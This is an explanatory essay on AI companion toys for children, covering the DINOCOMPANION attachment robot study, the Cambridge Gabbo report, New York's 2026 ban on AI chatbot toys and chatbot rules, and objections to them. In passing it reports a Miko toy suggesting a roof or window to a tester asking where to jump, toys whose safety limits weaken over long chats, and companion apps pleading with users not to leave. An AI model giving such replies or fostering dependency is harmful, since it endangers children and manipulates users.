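Some engineers want robots to support attachment instead of discouraging it. In *DINOCOMPANION*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) describe a talking toy dinosaur with a camera and a touch sensor, designed around Bowlby's attachment theory. They argue that children's digital lives lack soothing and encouragement to explore, and that a robot could supply both.

The team trained a language model on recordings of 128 pairs of children and caregivers, with children aged 2 to 10. Annotators rated possible replies from 1 to 7 for how good they were and from 0 to 4 for risk. Training then favoured replies with a high value of

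preference − λ × (1 + u) × risk

where u is the model's uncertainty and λ starts at 0.45. Suppose a playful reply scores 7 for preference and 3 for risk, while a duller one scores 5 and 0. If the model is certain (u = 0), the playful reply wins, with 7 − 0.45 × 3 = 5.65 against 5. If u is 1, the penalty doubles and the playful reply drops to 4.3, so the safer one wins.

Because a risky reply can still be selected, a second safeguard replaces any reply above a set risk level with a refusal. At the strictest setting, the robot refused 18% of the time and let through high-risk replies at a rate of 0.3%. At the setting the researchers recommend, the figures were 9% and 1.2%. If the 1.2% is a share of all replies, a child who sent the robot 100 messages a day would get about one high-risk reply daily. Caregivers can also watch through an online dashboard.

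Wang and colleagues evaluated the model on their own test of ten skills related to attachment. It averaged 57.2%, ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (53.4%), while human experts scored 72.3% on a sample of the tasks. The training data and the test both came from 128 child–caregiver pairs, apparently the same ones, which may have given the model an advantage over others that weren't trained on data from those families.

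The average also hides weak results on the skills that matter most for safety. The model scored 69.7% on detecting risks to attachment, below Gemini (86.5%) and the unmodified model it was built from (78.0%). It scored 37.6% on choosing a suitable response to a child's emotion, better than the unmodified model (29.8%) but far below Gemini (61.2%). Wang and colleagues report no trial of whether living with the robot makes children more secure or more dependent. They list "strong stickiness" as an aim in one design drawing, which is hard to reconcile with a toy that encourages a child to go off and explore.

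The University of Cambridge report on Gabbo gives nearly the opposite advice, recommending limits on how far toys encourage children to befriend or confide in them. It also calls for safety labels, clearer privacy policies and tighter controls on outside companies' access to AI models. It advises manufacturers to test toys with children and consult safeguarding specialists before selling them, and parents to keep the toys in shared rooms and join in.

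Both teams think that children need reliable comfort. They disagree about whether a machine can provide it, and whether a child would then seek less of it from adults. The dinosaur's score for responding to emotion supports the Cambridge researchers on the first question, although newer models may do much better. Nobody has good evidence on the second. The Cambridge advice is an untested precaution, based on a study of 14 children and a survey of professionals. But children would lose little if toys unnecessarily avoided inviting them to confide, whereas a toy that invited this and responded badly could hurt a child who has nobody else.

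Having caregivers join in has somewhat more support. Children interacted better with people after a programme with the robot Jibo in which caregivers took part. In a separate study of the chatbot Fluffo, Kim and colleagues linked a parent's presence to changes in brain activity, but this provides little evidence about safety.

### New York's toy ban

On 24 November 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a five-year ban on making, distributing or selling AI chatbot toys. It covers toys for children aged 12 and under, sold online or in shops (Hughes, 2026, *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY*), and takes effect on 22 February 2027 (The Dispute Index, 2026, *AI chatbot toy ban*). The amended bill lets the state's attorney general seek up to $15,000 a day for each violation without proving that anyone was hurt (New York State Senate, 2026, *An Act to amend the general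 business law*).

The ban applies only to toys that contain an "AI companion". The bill takes this term from New York's 2025 law on companion chatbots, which defined a companion as a system designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship. To qualify, a system had to remember earlier conversations in order to personalise later ones, ask unprompted questions about emotions, and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. All three were required, so a toy that forgot the child whenever it was switched off might remain legal even if it gave dangerous advice, such as how to light a match. Removing memory might weaken a child's bond with a toy, but it wouldn't prevent such advice.

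Under the bill, families can keep the toys they already own. The bill doesn't require companies to switch those toys off, so it wouldn't necessarily cause a sudden loss like the one Moxie's owners faced.

The amended bill does not require a study of the toys' effects, although its sponsor, Senator Andrew Gounardes, said the pause would let experts study them. His press release, the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes' Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate* (2026), describes a study by four state bodies. The original bill required a study within four years, covering educational value, developmental risks and parental controls, according to LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S09408* (2026). Unless someone else does the research, lawmakers may have little more evidence when the ban expires in 2032 than they have now. The ban could also hinder that research, because the amended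 bill has no exemption for it and "distribute" might cover scientists who lend toys to families.

The press release also overstates what is known when it says that children under five cannot yet tell AI from humans. Four-year-olds in Flanagan's study already tended to class Alexa and NAO with computers. The stronger argument is that nobody has shown these toys to be safe for young children.

### Rules for chatbots

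New York's October 2026 law covers chatbots used by anyone under 18. Yanes (2026) reports in *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* that companies must block "harmful features", including pretending to be a friend. Hughes adds features that foster emotional dependency, encourage self-harm or engage children in sexually explicit conversation. Hoodline (2026) reports that the attorney general can enforce the law and write the rules on age checks, that affected users can sue, and that the law takes effect 180 days after enactment, which means late April 2027.

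A ban on pretending to be a friend is easier to apply than a ban on fostering dependency, because a regulator can find the sentence "I'm your best friend" in a transcript. Researchers don't yet know whether memory, praise or a warm voice makes a teenager dependent, so companies may have to guess which features the second ban covers.

California's SB 243 defines a companion chatbot by what it can do, including meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship across conversations. That could cover a general assistant such as ChatGPT. New York's 2025 definition is narrower because it depends on what a system is designed for and excludes systems made and marketed mainly for research or technical help. Neither definition requires the user to feel attached. This makes sense for a law, since a company controls what its chatbot says but can't test a child for the four markers of attachment.

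SB 1119, signed into law in California in September 2026, adds time limits for minors and alerts to parents. In January 2026, state senator Steve Padilla proposed SB 867, a four-year moratorium on AI chatbot toys.

Other rules apply to these agents less directly. The US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act generally requires a parent's consent before a company collects personal data from a child under 13, but it doesn't restrict simulated friendship. The European Union's AI Act bans systems that exploit a person's age to distort their behaviour in ways that cause significant harm. It also bans software that infers emotions in schools from faces, voices or other bodily data, except for medical or safety reasons. That could stop a robot from inferring a child's feelings from a frown at school, but not at home. The EU's new toy safety regulation, which applies from 2030, requires manufacturers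 to consider children's mental health. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 mainly covers search engines and services on which users share content, so it is poorly suited to private conversations with a chatbot.

### What evidence supports each measure?

| Measure | Closest evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Saying that the agent has no feelings | Children aged 8 to 10 saw the robot as less human and trusted it less, and in one of two experiments felt less close to it | Effects after weeks of use |
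| Repeated reminders | Opinion and users' accounts | No trial with children |
| Banning friend-like language | Young people felt less close to a more formal chatbot | They read conversations and did not take part |
| Banning pleas when a user leaves | Adults left soonest after a friendly goodbye | No test with children |
| Time limits | Adults who chose to chat for longer were lonelier | Longer use may not have caused this |
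| Alerts to parents | No trial | Teenagers might stop confiding |
| Taking the toy away | Autistic children became more sociable over eight weeks | Parents also gave some of them more attention |

Banning pleas at the end of a conversation has some of the best support, because De Freitas's team randomly assigned the replies and one companion app already avoided such tactics. Users would also lose almost nothing. Another argument for time limits doesn't depend on loneliness. A November 2026 report by the consumer group PIRG, which Hughes summarises, found that some toys' safety limits weakened the longer a conversation went on. Short sessions could therefore prevent some bad replies even if they did nothing about attachment.

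Alerts could matter most in an emergency. If OpenAI's system did flag Adam Raine's messages about suicide, as his parents allege, an alert might have given them a chance to act. But a teenager who is afraid of her parents may stop telling the chatbot anything, or move to one that sends no alerts. Limiting alerts to signs of immediate danger would reduce this problem, but it would also miss subtler warning signs.

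### Objections to the laws

Businesses' main complaint is that the rules are too broad. The Business Council, a New York employers' group, opposed the state's chatbot bill in May 2026. It argues in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* (2026) that the bill's definitions would cover educational, research and general-purpose tools and in effect shut minors out of them. The worry is reasonable, because a tutoring chatbot that remembers a pupil's mistakes and asks how she feels about fractions has some of the same features as a companion chatbot.

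Regulators could reduce this problem by restricting what a chatbot says about itself instead of what subjects it covers. In Kim's experiment, the more formal chatbot also encouraged the student to talk to the group, without claiming to care about the student. A tutoring chatbot could follow such a rule and still teach fractions. The rule would be harder to apply to stories and role-play, where a character may need to say that it is sad. For example, a child practising an apology needs the chatbot to play the hurt friend.

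The Business Council says that requiring age checks contradicts the bill's standard of "actual knowledge", under which a company is responsible only if it knows that a user is a minor. Supporters can reply that without age checks, this standard rewards companies for not finding out users' ages. But to identify children, a company must check adults too, which may mean collecting identity documents or pictures of faces from people who came to discuss private matters. The privacy risk depends largely on the attorney general's rules, which could require companies to delete this information once they have checked a user's age.

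The Toy Association opposes moratoriums and supports studying the toys instead, according to The Dispute Index. A ban removes well-made toys along with bad ones. Gounardes's press release describes a Miko robot suggesting a roof or a window to a tester who asked where to jump from. A mandatory safety test before sale could keep such a toy off the market without banning every competitor, and it would be closer to what the Cambridge researchers recommend. But such a test could not detect harm that takes years to appear, which is the strongest reason for a moratorium.

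How much children lose from the ban is uncertain. Studies of social robots have found modest benefits on average, but few tested the AI toys now on sale, and whether such toys help with language remains untested. Therapists can probably keep using robots, because the ban relies on a federal definition of a toy as something made for a child of 12 or younger to play with. For five years, a shy six-year-old won't be able to practise talking with a new AI toy at home, though she can still practise with a parent or a friend.
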